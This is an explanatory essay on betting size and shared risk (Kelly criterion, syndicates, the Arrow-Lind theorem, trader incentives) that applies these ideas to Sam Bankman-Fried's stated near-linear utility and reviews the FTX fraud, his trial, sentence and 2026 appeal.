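Suppose 1,000 people with $10 million each stake everything on separate 51% coins, ten times in a row. On average about one of them wins every toss and ends with $10.24 billion. There is a 30% chance that nobody does and all the money is lost. Now suppose the same people make these bets as traders at a firm with $10 billion, which pools the money after each round and divides it equally among them again. About 490 traders lose their whole stakes in each round, but the firm gives them new ones from the pool. After ten rounds the firm's expected capital is $12.2 billion, the same as the expected total for the separate owners. But the firm's median capital is also about that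 much, and it has only about a 3% chance of ending with less than it started with.

*Art of risking everything* suggests that a group whose members each stake all their own money could suit people who care more about the group than about themselves. A group that shared its money could do even better by dividing it up again after each round, as the firm does.

The firm also has to take back its traders' winnings. A trader who starts with 0.1% of the capital and always stakes his whole book controls about 3% of the firm after five straight wins, which is over the Kelly limit for the 51% coin, and about 6% after six, which is over the critical fraction. A firm that lets successful traders keep reinvesting everything will eventually have one who controls too much of its capital.

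### Why sharing a risk makes it cheaper

A firm with many owners can bear more risk than one of them could alone. Suppose people who each have $10 million and logarithmic utility split the $1 million bet on the 51% coin equally.

| People sharing the bet | Stake per person | Cost of risk per person | Total cost of risk | Total value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
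| 2 | $500,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $5 | $500 | $19,500 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 5 cents | $50 | $19,950 |

Dividing the bet equally among n people divides each person's variance, and so each person's cost of bearing the risk, by n². The total cost across all n people is therefore divided by n. It is the same for a thousand people with $10 million each as for one person with $10 billion. Samuelson recommended this kind of division to his lunch companion.

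People who differ in wealth or caution should not take equal shares. If someone with risk tolerance τ takes a share k of a bet with variance σ², his cost is k²σ²/(2τ). The total cost is lowest when each share is proportional to the person's risk tolerance, and it is then

σ² / (2 × the sum of everyone's risk tolerances)

So for small risks the group behaves like one person whose risk tolerance is the sum of its members' risk tolerances. Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues find the same result for a whole economy of people who agree about the probabilities (*Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, 1986).

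Smith gives an example with three shareholders who have risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. For small risks, they should own 24%, 40% and 36% of the firm. Smith then considers an even chance of $5 million or nothing, which has an expected value of $2.5 million. With nearly the same shares, the shareholders together value the gamble at about $2.15 million. By their utility functions, none of them would value the whole gamble, held alone, at more than about $1.71 million, and the most cautious would value it at only $1.23 million.

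The general theory comes from Robert Wilson's 1968 paper on syndicates, groups that choose a risk together and divide the result. Wilson asked when a group whose members divide each possible payoff in the best way they can will act like a single decision-maker. The simplest contracts are linear, giving each member a fixed share of the payoff plus or minus a fixed sum. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result by showing that when members disagree about the probabilities, linear contracts are enough for the group to act like a single decision-maker but are not necessary.

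#### How much risk the owners want

If an owner's stake in a firm is a small part of his wealth, he may want the firm to take far more risk than the Kelly criterion allows. Smith's example is a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 of shares in a firm worth $10 billion. He bears one millionth of whatever the firm wins or loses, so he wants it to act as if its risk tolerance were a million times his own, or $100 billion. That is ten times the value of the firm, which corresponds to a γ of 0.1.

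At that γ, the firm would stake about 20% of its capital on each toss of the 51% coin and almost surely dwindle in the long run. This need not hurt the shareholder. If his total wealth is $600,000, as Smith assumes, he has a γ of 6, and his share of the firm's stake is 0.33% of his wealth, which is the best stake for him. But he has to keep 1.67% of his wealth in the firm, which means putting in more money after it loses. Shareholders of a firm close to collapse may be unwilling to do that, or may do it too late.

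Companies are usually much more cautious. Smith cites interviews in which top executives typically gave risk tolerances of about a sixth of the book value of their firm's equity. Smith thinks a firm's risk tolerance should be at least its whole value if shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in it, and argues that the lower figures may reflect managers' interests. A manager with a γ of 6 and all his wealth in the firm would choose a risk tolerance of a sixth of its value. In the model, Smith leaves out any link between the firm's risks and the shareholders' other income, and assumes that the payoffs already include the costs of bankruptcy and a damaged reputation.

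The Kelly fraction is therefore a sensible upper limit for a trading firm whose owners have most of their wealth in it, and the rule s ≤ m is right or even generous. A firm with diversified owners could accept larger books.

### The risk that sharing cannot remove

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed that if a government spreads the result of a public project over enough taxpayers, the total cost of the risk falls towards zero, so the government can judge the project by its expected benefit alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that this depends on spreading each risk among many people, not on pooling many investments. A government with only one risky project could therefore rely on the result.

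Besides a large population, the theorem needs each person's share of the result to shrink towards zero as the population grows, and the result to be independent of people's other income. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, argue that these two conditions rarely hold. The returns on roads and basic industries rise and fall with national income. Some projects benefit only a small group, and others, such as an electricity grid, have to grow with the population. Taxes can also create a link between a project's result and people's incomes. *Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* quotes Arrow and Lind's statement that their results depend on independence, and holds that the vast majority of projects do not meet this condition.

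A short calculation shows what happens without independence. Suppose n identical people, each with risk tolerance τ and uncertain income y, share a project with profit z. Taking a share of 1/n raises the variance of a person's total income by var(z)/n² + 2 cov(y, z)/n, where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Dividing by 2τ and adding up over n people gives

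total cost of risk ≈ var(z)/(2nτ) + cov(y, z)/τ

The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Magill, 1984) proves a general version for people with different incomes and utility functions. As the shares become very small, the risk specific to the project disappears, but the risk it shares with people's incomes remains. If the project tends to pay when their other income is low, the remaining term is negative, so the project is worth more than its expected profit.

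A firm can use the same formula with its capital in place of τ and its other bets in place of y. Suppose the firm has $10 billion, and its other bets have a standard deviation of $500 million per round. A trader proposes the $1 million bet on the 51% coin. The bet's own risk lowers its value to the firm by $50. If the bet has a correlation of 0.1 with the firm's other results, the shared risk lowers it by another $5,000. At a correlation of 0.4, the shared risk lowers it by $20,000, which is the whole expected profit. At a correlation of −0.1, the bet is worth about $25,000 to the firm, more than its expected profit of $20,000.

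### A thousand traders with the same bet

Suppose each of the 1,000 traders stakes his whole book, 0.1% of the firm, on a 51% bet. Each of them is far inside the limit of 2%. By the growth formula for correlated bets, the firm's growth rate per round is about

0.02 − 0.0005 × (1 + 999ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two traders' bets.

| Correlation between traders' bets | Standard deviation of the firm's return per round | Growth rate per round | Median capital after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
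|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1.95% | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 1.45% | 4.3 |
| 0.02 | 14.5% | 0.95% | 2.6 |
| 0.039 | 20% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 31.8% | −3.0% | 0.05 |

The expected capital after 100 rounds is 7.2 times the starting sum in every row. Above a correlation of about 0.02, the firm stakes more than is best for it, and above about 0.04 its growth rate is negative. If all the bets had the same result, the firm would lose everything in its first bad round. A trader cannot tell any of this from his own book, because his chance of winning and his possible loss are the same in every row.

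The firm can fix the problem by cutting every trader's limit. At a correlation of 0.1, the best stake is about 0.02% of the capital per trader, or $2 million instead of $10 million, which raises the growth rate from −3.0% to about 0.2% per round. Whoever sets the limit has to know what all the traders are doing, since the right figure depends on the correlation between their bets. Where possible, the firm should instead find the risk that the bets share and hedge it. If the traders all own bank shares, for example, the firm can sell short an index of banks and keep each trader's bet on which banks will do better.

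Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, uses aeroplane engines to show the danger of small correlations in his book *The Laws of Trading*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) reviewed. If each of two engines has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between the failures makes a double failure about 100 times as likely.

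### What trading firms teach

Bankman-Fried worked at Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, before he started the trading firm Alameda Research. Jane Street does not publish its rules on bet size, and it restricts what staff can say in public. Its public guide for job applicants, *Probability & Markets*, introduces probability, expected value and market making, which means offering both to buy and to sell at stated prices.

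According to an outside account, Hobart's *Understanding Jane Street*, interns finish their placement with a contest in which each gets 100 poker chips. They spend half a day answering brainteasers and betting according to how confident they are in their answers. One problem apparently asks them to bet on how long it will take them to solve it. Hobart thinks the contest tests whether interns know when to risk how much, and that it weeds out people who would risk everything on a single trade, because no trade is good enough to justify that. An intern in this contest is in the same position as an owner, because no firm will replace the chips they lose.

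The National's *How FTX recruited pedigree talent but ran sketchy operations* (2022) reports, citing people who know Jane Street's practices, that the firm drills new traders in risk from the moment they arrive. The firm examines its trading partners' finances, models possible catastrophes and studies its losses. It also sets aside an unusually large share of its capital for hedging and keeps a "doomsday trade" that would pay out if the US stock market crashed.

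Hobart describes a firm that regularly buys put options, which pay when prices fall below a set level. The options almost always lose money, and they lose money on average, so an agent that looked only at the expected profit of each trade would never buy them. But a firm that trades for others can earn the most during a crash, if it still has capital. Suppose $1 million of options pays $15 million in a crash, which has a 5% probability, and nothing otherwise, so the options lose $250,000 on average. If the firm can earn 50% on every dollar it has during a crash, the options are worth $1.125 million to it, while $1 million kept in cash is worth $1.025 million, so even a firm with linear utility should buy the options.

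The National reports that Jane Street's revenue rose 54% to $10.6 billion in the 12 months after the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. That is consistent with Hobart's explanation, although the options were only one of many possible causes.

Trading firms must also guard against a single mistake that their own software repeats. Yaron Minsky, who led Jane Street's move to its current programming language, warned in 2011 that a program making the same bad decision over and over was the fastest way for a trading firm to destroy itself. About a year later, a new system at Knight Capital accidentally activated old code and turned 212 orders into some 4 million, covering 397 million shares. The firm was ruined within hours. Each order might have been within a sensible limit, but they all came from the same error, so they were in effect one bet. Minsky has said that Jane Street has many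 ways to switch its systems off, including a physical red button.

The rule in Lebron's book for dividing work between traders and the firm is to take only the risks one is paid to take and hedge the rest. Lebron also warns that trades that look different can turn out to be the same trade. Together, these accounts describe firms that let traders pursue expected profit on individual bets but manage the firm's survival separately. The accounts come from former staff and outside writers, and none gives the actual limits.

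### When bonuses reward risk

So far the traders have wanted the firm to make money, but a bonus can give a trader a reason to take risks that are bad for the firm. Suppose a firm pays a trader 20% of any profit he makes in a year, and nothing if he loses. He can stake a total of $10 million over the year.

| What the trader does | Expected profit before the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected result for the firm |
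|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bets of $100,000 on the 51% coin | $200,000 | $101,000 | $99,000 |
| One bet of $10 million on the 51% coin | $200,000 | $1,020,000 | −$820,000 |
| One bet of $10 million on a fair coin | 0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| One bet of $10 million on a 49% coin | −$200,000 | $980,000 | −$1,180,000 |

Putting all the money on one toss leaves the expected profit unchanged but makes the expected bonus ten times as large. The trader then earns nearly as much on average from an unfavourable coin as from a favourable one. The firm loses mostly because of the bonus rather than its risk aversion. With capital of $10 billion, the risk of a $10 million bet costs it about $5,000, but the bonus turns an expected profit of $200,000 into an expected loss of $820,000. If all 1,000 traders did this on independent coins, the firm would lose about 8% of its capital a year on average, even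 though every bet had a positive edge.

Lebron discusses the same problem in hedge funds, where managers often receive 20% of profits. A common remedy is a high-water mark, under which a manager earns a bonus only on profits that take the fund above its previous peak. Suppose the trader stakes $10 million on a fair coin in each of two years. A high-water mark reduces his total expected bonuses from $2 million to $1.5 million, because a win in the second year earns him nothing if it only makes up for a loss in the first. But a fund manager can avoid the mark by closing the fund after a loss and opening a new one. A trader can move to another firm, and according to the review of Lebron's book, one with a decent record could probably do so even after losing everything. If he moves after a first-year loss, his expected bonuses are $2 million again.

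Making the trader pay 20% of losses as well removes the reward for gambling, but it can make him far too cautious. A trader with $5 million of his own and logarithmic utility would risk at most 2% of it, or $100,000, on the 51% coin. Because he bears one-fifth of the result, he would stake $500,000 of the firm's money, while the firm would like him to stake all $10 million. Smith notes that economists expect such caution when pay schemes make risk-averse managers bear some of the risk.

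*Art of risking everything* describes how venture capital firms deal with similar caution in start-up founders. Citing the law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley, it explains that founders are reluctant to gamble with the company because they have too much at stake in it. The investors let them sell some shares early and promise them a soft landing if the company fails, and in return the founders pursue riskier strategies. An investor in many start-ups gains from these strategies as a firm does from bold traders, provided that the start-ups don't all fail together.

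Lebron's preferred solution is for the people who take the risks to own the money. Suppose the trader is paid with a 0.1% share of the $10 billion firm, and this $10 million is all his wealth. If he stakes his $10 million trading book on the 51% coin, he gains or loses $10,000 himself. The bet is worth $200 to him on average and the risk lowers that value by about $5, so he wants to take it, and he would refuse a fair coin. But the bet earns the firm $200,000 on average and him only $200, which may not be enough to make him look hard for the next one. The reviewer of Lebron's book, a salaried tech employee with shares in his employer, makes this objection and says he wrote the review during working hours.

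## Sam Bankman-Fried's case for near-linear utility, and what happened

Sam Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, founded Alameda Research in 2017 and opened the FTX exchange in 2019. He controlled both companies, so he was no longer a trader handling a small share of someone else's capital. But he planned to give away nearly all his money, and he argued that a donor, like such a trader, should value money almost linearly and take large risks to make more of it. His reason was that one donor's fortune is tiny next to everything the world spends on its problems.

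### Why a donor might value money linearly

Bankman-Fried explained his reasoning in April 2022 to Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". Donors could in theory run out of good things to fund, but he guessed that they could spend at least $100 billion before that became a risk. Reducing the harm from a single tropical disease can take a billion dollars a year, and governments spend tens of trillions.

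Wiblin agreed. A person who spends money on himself gains little from a second fortune and loses a great deal if he is wiped out, so it would be madness for him to gamble $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. For an altruist, Wiblin thought, the gamble was "not so crazy". *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* defends the same distinction with a choice between a sure $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. If other donors already hold money for the same causes, and the value of the total is logarithmic, the gamble is the better choice when the others hold more than about $11.5 billion. A donor can therefore accept a 90% chance of failure without having linear utility, provided enough other money is available.

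Bankman-Fried said he had used this kind of calculation when deciding to found FTX. He gave it a 20% chance of success, a higher estimate than anyone else's at the company. The leading exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, so even after heavy discounts he valued the attempt at perhaps a billion dollars. The bet was sensible under almost any utility function because he was not staking everything. Alameda was already profitable and could keep trading if the exchange failed.

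He also defended much larger stakes. In May 2022 the journalist Jacob Goldstein suggested to him that people should go really big even if they will probably end up with zero, and he replied that this was "absolutely right" for anyone who cares linearly about money. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, collect this and similar statements. They consider near-zero risk aversion a valid personal choice, but say they have never met anyone else who made important financial decisions that way. They also argue that someone with these preferences would go bust quickly by repeatedly putting everything into options that pay only after a large rise in share prices. Such options have a positive expected profit when fairly priced, because shares tend to rise over time.

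### The bet in the December 2020 thread

In a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020, Bankman-Fried described a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. He wrote that the Kelly criterion suggests a stake of only $10,000 for someone with $100,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility function was "closer to linear" than logarithmic.

His figure for the Kelly stake is right. The table compares it with other stakes. The last column gives the lowest chance of winning at which the bankroll would not shrink in the long run.

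| Stake fraction | Growth rate per bet | Median after ten bets (start $100,000) | Lowest safe chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.60 | $38.8 million | 1.5% |
| 50% (his choice) | 0.23 | $977,000 | 7.5% |
| 62% (critical fraction) | about 0 | $100,000 | 10% |
| 100% (linear) | minus infinity | 0 | 100% |

A 50% stake is below the critical fraction, so repeating this bet would not ruin him, but his money would grow at less than 40% of the highest possible rate. In about a third of runs, he would lose all of the first ten bets and have $98 left. A Kelly bettor who lost the same ten bets would still have about $35,000.

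The larger stake also leaves much less room for error. If the true chance of winning were 7% instead of 10%, a bettor who always staked half his money would almost surely see it shrink towards zero, while the mistake would hardly affect the Kelly bettor. Haghani and White use a version of the bet that wins 1% of the time, and think most affluent people would stake between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth on it. The Kelly stake for this version is about 1% and the critical fraction about 6%, so staking half would be far too much.

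A stake of 50% is also much more cautious than the thread's reasoning implies. If the $100,000 is all the bettor has, 50% is the best stake for someone with a relative risk aversion, γ, of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility (γ = 1) than to linear utility (γ = 0). Someone with square-root utility (γ = 0.5) would stake 99%.

### How much other money there has to be

Bankman-Fried's main reason for betting more than the Kelly criterion recommends was that a donor should count other people's money as well as their own. He wrote that maximising the expected value of log(W + $1 trillion), where W is the donor's own wealth, is very similar to maximising expected W, as long as W is much less than $1 trillion.

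The mathematics is correct. With this function, a donor with wealth W has a relative risk aversion towards changes in his own fortune of W divided by W + $1 trillion, which is his share of the whole pool. For someone with $100,000, that share is one ten-millionth, so he should stake all of it on the 10% bet and ignore risk on almost any bet of that size. Bankman-Fried claimed this only for sums in the thousands or millions.

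By early 2022 his fortune was about $20 billion. Under the capital-share rule, a donor can stake his whole fortune on a 51–49 bet only if it is no more than 2% of all the money serving the same ends. For a $20 billion fortune, other people must hold at least $980 billion of that money. Another trillion dollars is therefore only just enough, and only if it serves the same ends.

The causes he cared about had far less. He supported effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and time. Wiblin quoted an estimate of $46 billion committed to that kind of philanthropy, and introduced Bankman-Fried as its biggest single funder. The next table shows how good an even-money bet would have to be before he could stake all $20 billion on it, for various amounts of other money.

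| Other money for the same ends | His share of the total | Chance of winning needed | Growth rate of the total if he stakes it all on the 51% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $980 billion | 2% | 51% | 0.0002 |
| $100 billion | 17% | 58% | −0.011 |
| $46 billion | 30% | 65% | −0.042 |
| $26 billion | 43% | 72% | −0.095 |

The last row applies if the $46 billion already included his fortune, and the second-to-last row applies if it did not. Either way, he could treat bets of a few hundred million dollars almost linearly, but not bets of his whole fortune.

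A defender can reply that $46 billion is the wrong total, because governments and other charities also pay for vaccines and malaria treatment, and future donors will add more. This reply is strong for a cause like global health, where one donor's gains or losses barely change what the next dollar can do. It is weaker for causes that few others fund, such as preventing nuclear war, one of the areas Bankman-Fried was looking into. Government spending on pensions and roads does not replace a lost grant for that work.

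How fast good opportunities run out also matters. In the same interview, Wiblin said that committed funds had been growing by 35% a year, much faster than donors could spend them well, and that the next project funded in ten years would be noticeably more mediocre. If so, extra money was already losing value. Bankman-Fried blamed a lack of imagination, and said he had a list of about six things that might deserve $1 billion within two years. He replied similarly to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He could see billions of dollars a year being well spent, but he conceded that people would first have to find new ways to spend the money.

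His own forecasts came close to the amount at which he thought money might lose its value. He told Wiblin there was about an even chance that he would eventually give away more than $50 billion. If other donors had $26 billion or more, doubling his $50 billion would take the total past $100 billion.

He also accepted an argument for keeping a reserve. Discussing with Wiblin how quickly donors should give, he said that a plan to spend 80% of the money within five years could be a big problem, because something better might come along in the sixth. The same argument counts against betting all of it, since a foundation that loses everything cannot fund the better project either. The chance of winning a second $20 billion would not make up for that if the project needed only $20 billion.

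#### Money that falls at the same time

The other money also has to keep its value when his bet fails. Suppose the pool holds another $980 billion, whose value has a standard deviation of 5% per round. Staking $20 billion on the 51% coin has an expected profit of $400 million, but the bet's own risk offsets $200 million of that. If the bet has a correlation of 0.2 with the rest of the pool, the shared risk offsets another $196 million, leaving about $4 million.

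Bankman-Fried's fortune depended heavily on cryptocurrency prices, which crashed in 2022. Any other donor with a crypto fortune would have lost money in the same months. Donors whose wealth came from elsewhere were better placed to replace his giving, but the movement he supported had few on his scale.

#### Losses that fall on other people

The argument for near-linear utility covers only the donor's own money. Haghani and White say so in a footnote, adding that risk preferences do not justify fraud or the misuse of client money. Customers who lose their savings have sharply diminishing returns to money, so losing $10,000 can hurt them far more than the same sum would help as part of a billion-dollar grant. A utilitarian has to count that harm, as well as the damage to the causes when their biggest supporter fails. In November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with Bankman-Fried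 saying that it no longer endorsed presenting him as a positive example.

### Doubling the Earth

Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in their interview that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, meaning a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, and that he felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, assuming that the two Earths could not interact, so that the second would really double the value. He said he would also keep playing double or nothing. When Cowen asked whether this would eventually leave the world with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

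As with all-in bets on the 51% coin, each round raises the expected number of Earths and lowers the chance that any are left. If the game never ends, the chance that any Earths are left is zero, and so is the expected final number, so his answer works only if the game stops at some point.

Bankman-Fried's argument about donors does not apply to Cowen's game, because it depends on other money surviving a loss. In Cowen's game the stake includes every government, every other donor and everyone they might help, so the player's capital share is 1. His edge is 2%. The stake is also value itself, so it doesn't matter that each extra dollar does less good.

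Someone can justify refusing the bet by holding that a second Earth adds slightly less value than the first. Anyone who values the second Earth at under 96% of the first should turn down even a single round.

A stronger form of this view sets an upper limit on value, as Kenneth Arrow proposed for the St Petersburg game. Suppose V Earths are worth V/(V + k), which never exceeds 1 and reaches one half at k Earths. An agent with this function plays as long as V is no more than k/49. If k is 49 or less, it gains nothing from the first round. If k is 1,000, it plays until it has 32 Earths, which it has a 3.5% chance of reaching. An upper limit prevents endless play, but the agent refuses the first round only if the limit is fairly low.

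A low limit leads to odd choices when an agent already has a lot. With k = 49, an agent with 4,900 Earths would refuse any gamble with a 1% chance of losing them all, however many Earths it could win. The value of saving this planet would also depend on how many others are inhabited, including planets nobody here could ever reach.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another approach in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), in which a person can value every Earth equally and still give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability. The 51% chance of two Earths then counts as 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths, which is worse than keeping one, so this person refuses the game. Lowering the weight from 0.51 to just below 0.5 would be enough for a refusal. The theory violates a principle that most decision theorists accept, that changing an outcome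 two options have in common should not change which of them is better. Utilitarians who want to follow expected value will probably find this no easier to accept than an upper limit.

Others refuse the bet because they do not think that creating people makes up for killing people. The 51% chance of a new Earth does nothing for the eight billion who would die in the other 49% of cases, and none of them has agreed to the bet. Bankman-Fried had rejected this view earlier in the interview, when he agreed with Cowen's suggestion that it is cheaper to create new lives than to extend existing ones. Someone who agrees with Bankman-Fried and sees no upper limit to value cannot easily justify refusing to play.

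### What happened at Alameda and FTX

FTX held its customers' deposits so they could trade cryptocurrencies. Alameda was its largest customer and main market maker. The appeals court's opinion, FindLaw's *United States v. Bankman-Fried*, reviews the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as the law requires after a conviction. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built special privileges into its code. These let Alameda withdraw money without limit and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some customers who thought they were depositing money with FTX were sending it to Alameda's bank account. Bankman-Fried kept saying publicly that customers' funds were safe.

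Alameda also borrowed heavily from outside lenders. Caroline Ellison, who became its chief executive after Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2021, was the main witness against him. She testified that he told her to borrow as much as she could on any terms she could get, according to Molly White's newsletter article *The FTX trial, day five*. Lenders could demand repayment of many of these loans at any time, but Alameda put the money into young companies whose shares it could not sell quickly.

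In 2021 Bankman-Fried asked Ellison to work out what would happen if Alameda invested another $3 billion in such companies. She concluded that Alameda would find it almost impossible to repay its loans if they all came due at once. She believed it would then have to use customers' money, but Bankman-Fried went ahead with the investments.

In late 2021 Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by over $40 billion. Interest rates rose in 2022 and cryptocurrency prices crashed, and by June the gap had shrunk to about $10 billion. Alameda's lenders recalled some of their loans, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money. According to Michigan Public's *She's the star witness against Sam Bankman-Fried. Her testimony was explosive* (2023), she called this "the only option on the table". By late summer Alameda had taken more than $14 billion from customers.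 She also prepared seven alternative balance sheets for one lender, and Bankman-Fried chose one that made Alameda's debts look small.

On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

#### Testimony about risk

Ellison described Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk in much the same terms he had used in public. The Block's *Inside the trial* reports her testimony that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and told her he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. She also recalled him saying he would accept a coin flip that could lose him $10 million if he could win slightly more. According to Fortune (2023), she called him a utilitarian who thought only maximising utility mattered morally.

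Bankman-Fried denied defrauding anyone. He testified that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, so he believed it could repay customers, and that his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk management team. He said he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX only in October 2022. At sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that this statement was perjury.

#### Conviction and appeal

In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*), he stole over $8 billion from customers and defrauded FTX's investors of more than $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of more than $1.3 billion.

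The Second Circuit appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. His main argument was that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX and Alameda had enough assets to repay everyone in time. The court relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that fraud does not require an intent to cause a financial loss. The Second Circuit held that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it, and that any later rise in the value of his investments was irrelevant.

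Kaplan had denied Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* reports that the pardon he requested would take effect only after he had served his sentence.

Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case on 10 September 2026. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists two questions: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial for this kind of fraud, and whether the forfeiture is unconstitutionally large. The government's response was due on 16 November. When EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) appeared in late October, the court had set no date for deciding whether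 to take the case.

### Why the fraud is weak evidence about his utility

Judge Kaplan thought the crimes followed from Bankman-Fried's philosophy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports his view that Bankman-Fried ran his companies by "betting on expected value", weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes him saying that Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin over the survival of civilisation. Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) puts a version of that remark beside the exchange about doubling the Earth. The defence had told the court that Bankman-Fried makes decisions with maths in his head and without malice. According to White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, the prosecutor Nick Roos replied that in that case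 he would do it again if he thought the maths justified it.

This reading has some support, since he had stated his views publicly well before the collapse. But staking other people's money is weak evidence of how averse to risk someone is. Suppose a man with $10 billion secretly bets $8 billion of his customers' money on a fair coin, keeps the profit if he wins and leaves them with the loss. He has an even chance of ending with $18 billion and otherwise still has his $10 billion. If he ignores the customers and the chance of prison, he gains from this bet whether his utility is linear, logarithmic or even more risk-averse, so his willingness to take the money, rather than his attitude to risk, sets him apart from an honest person.

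The chance of prison makes the bet risky for Bankman-Fried, and a more cautious person would need better odds to take it. But nobody knows how likely he thought he was to get caught.

The decision to repay lenders with customers' money in mid-2022 is even harder to interpret. By Ellison's account, Alameda would otherwise have failed to repay its loans. A linear agent might gamble to avoid that, but so might a very risk-averse one, since an agent with logarithmic utility and no scruples would do almost anything to escape certain bankruptcy.

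Some of the spending did not fit a donor trying to do as much good as possible with every dollar. The appeals court described property purchases and a lavish lifestyle, and Kaplan thought the political donations were meant to raise Bankman-Fried's own profile.

The fall in Alameda's value doesn't settle the question either, because even a bettor who keeps to the Kelly fraction is certain to suffer a fall that large if he never stops betting. Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed without having declared any preference for linear utility.

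The $3 billion of investments in 2021 are better evidence. Bankman-Fried made them after Ellison had shown him the danger, when Alameda was worth far more than its debts and nothing forced him to gamble. This fits an agent with very little aversion to risk, but it also fits a more cautious one who overestimated his edge, and Bankman-Fried does seem to have been overconfident. In April 2022, seven months before FTX went bankrupt, he told Wiblin that something "real bad" would have to happen for him to end up giving away less than $1 billion, and that the chance of this was below 10%.

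Some of the investments did very well. Alameda's $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic was worth an estimated $1.4 billion by the time of the sentencing. By the summer of 2026 the FTX estate had scheduled payments that would bring customers with approved claims to 105% of what they were owed, valued in dollars at November 2022 prices. Some customers objected that they had missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Kaplan compared the recovery to a thief betting his loot in Las Vegas and winning, and said that paying the money back would not entitle the thief to a shorter sentence. The gains are also weak evidence that the stakes were sensible, because an investment with an excellent expected value can still be too large for a firm that bought it with loans its lenders could recall at any time.
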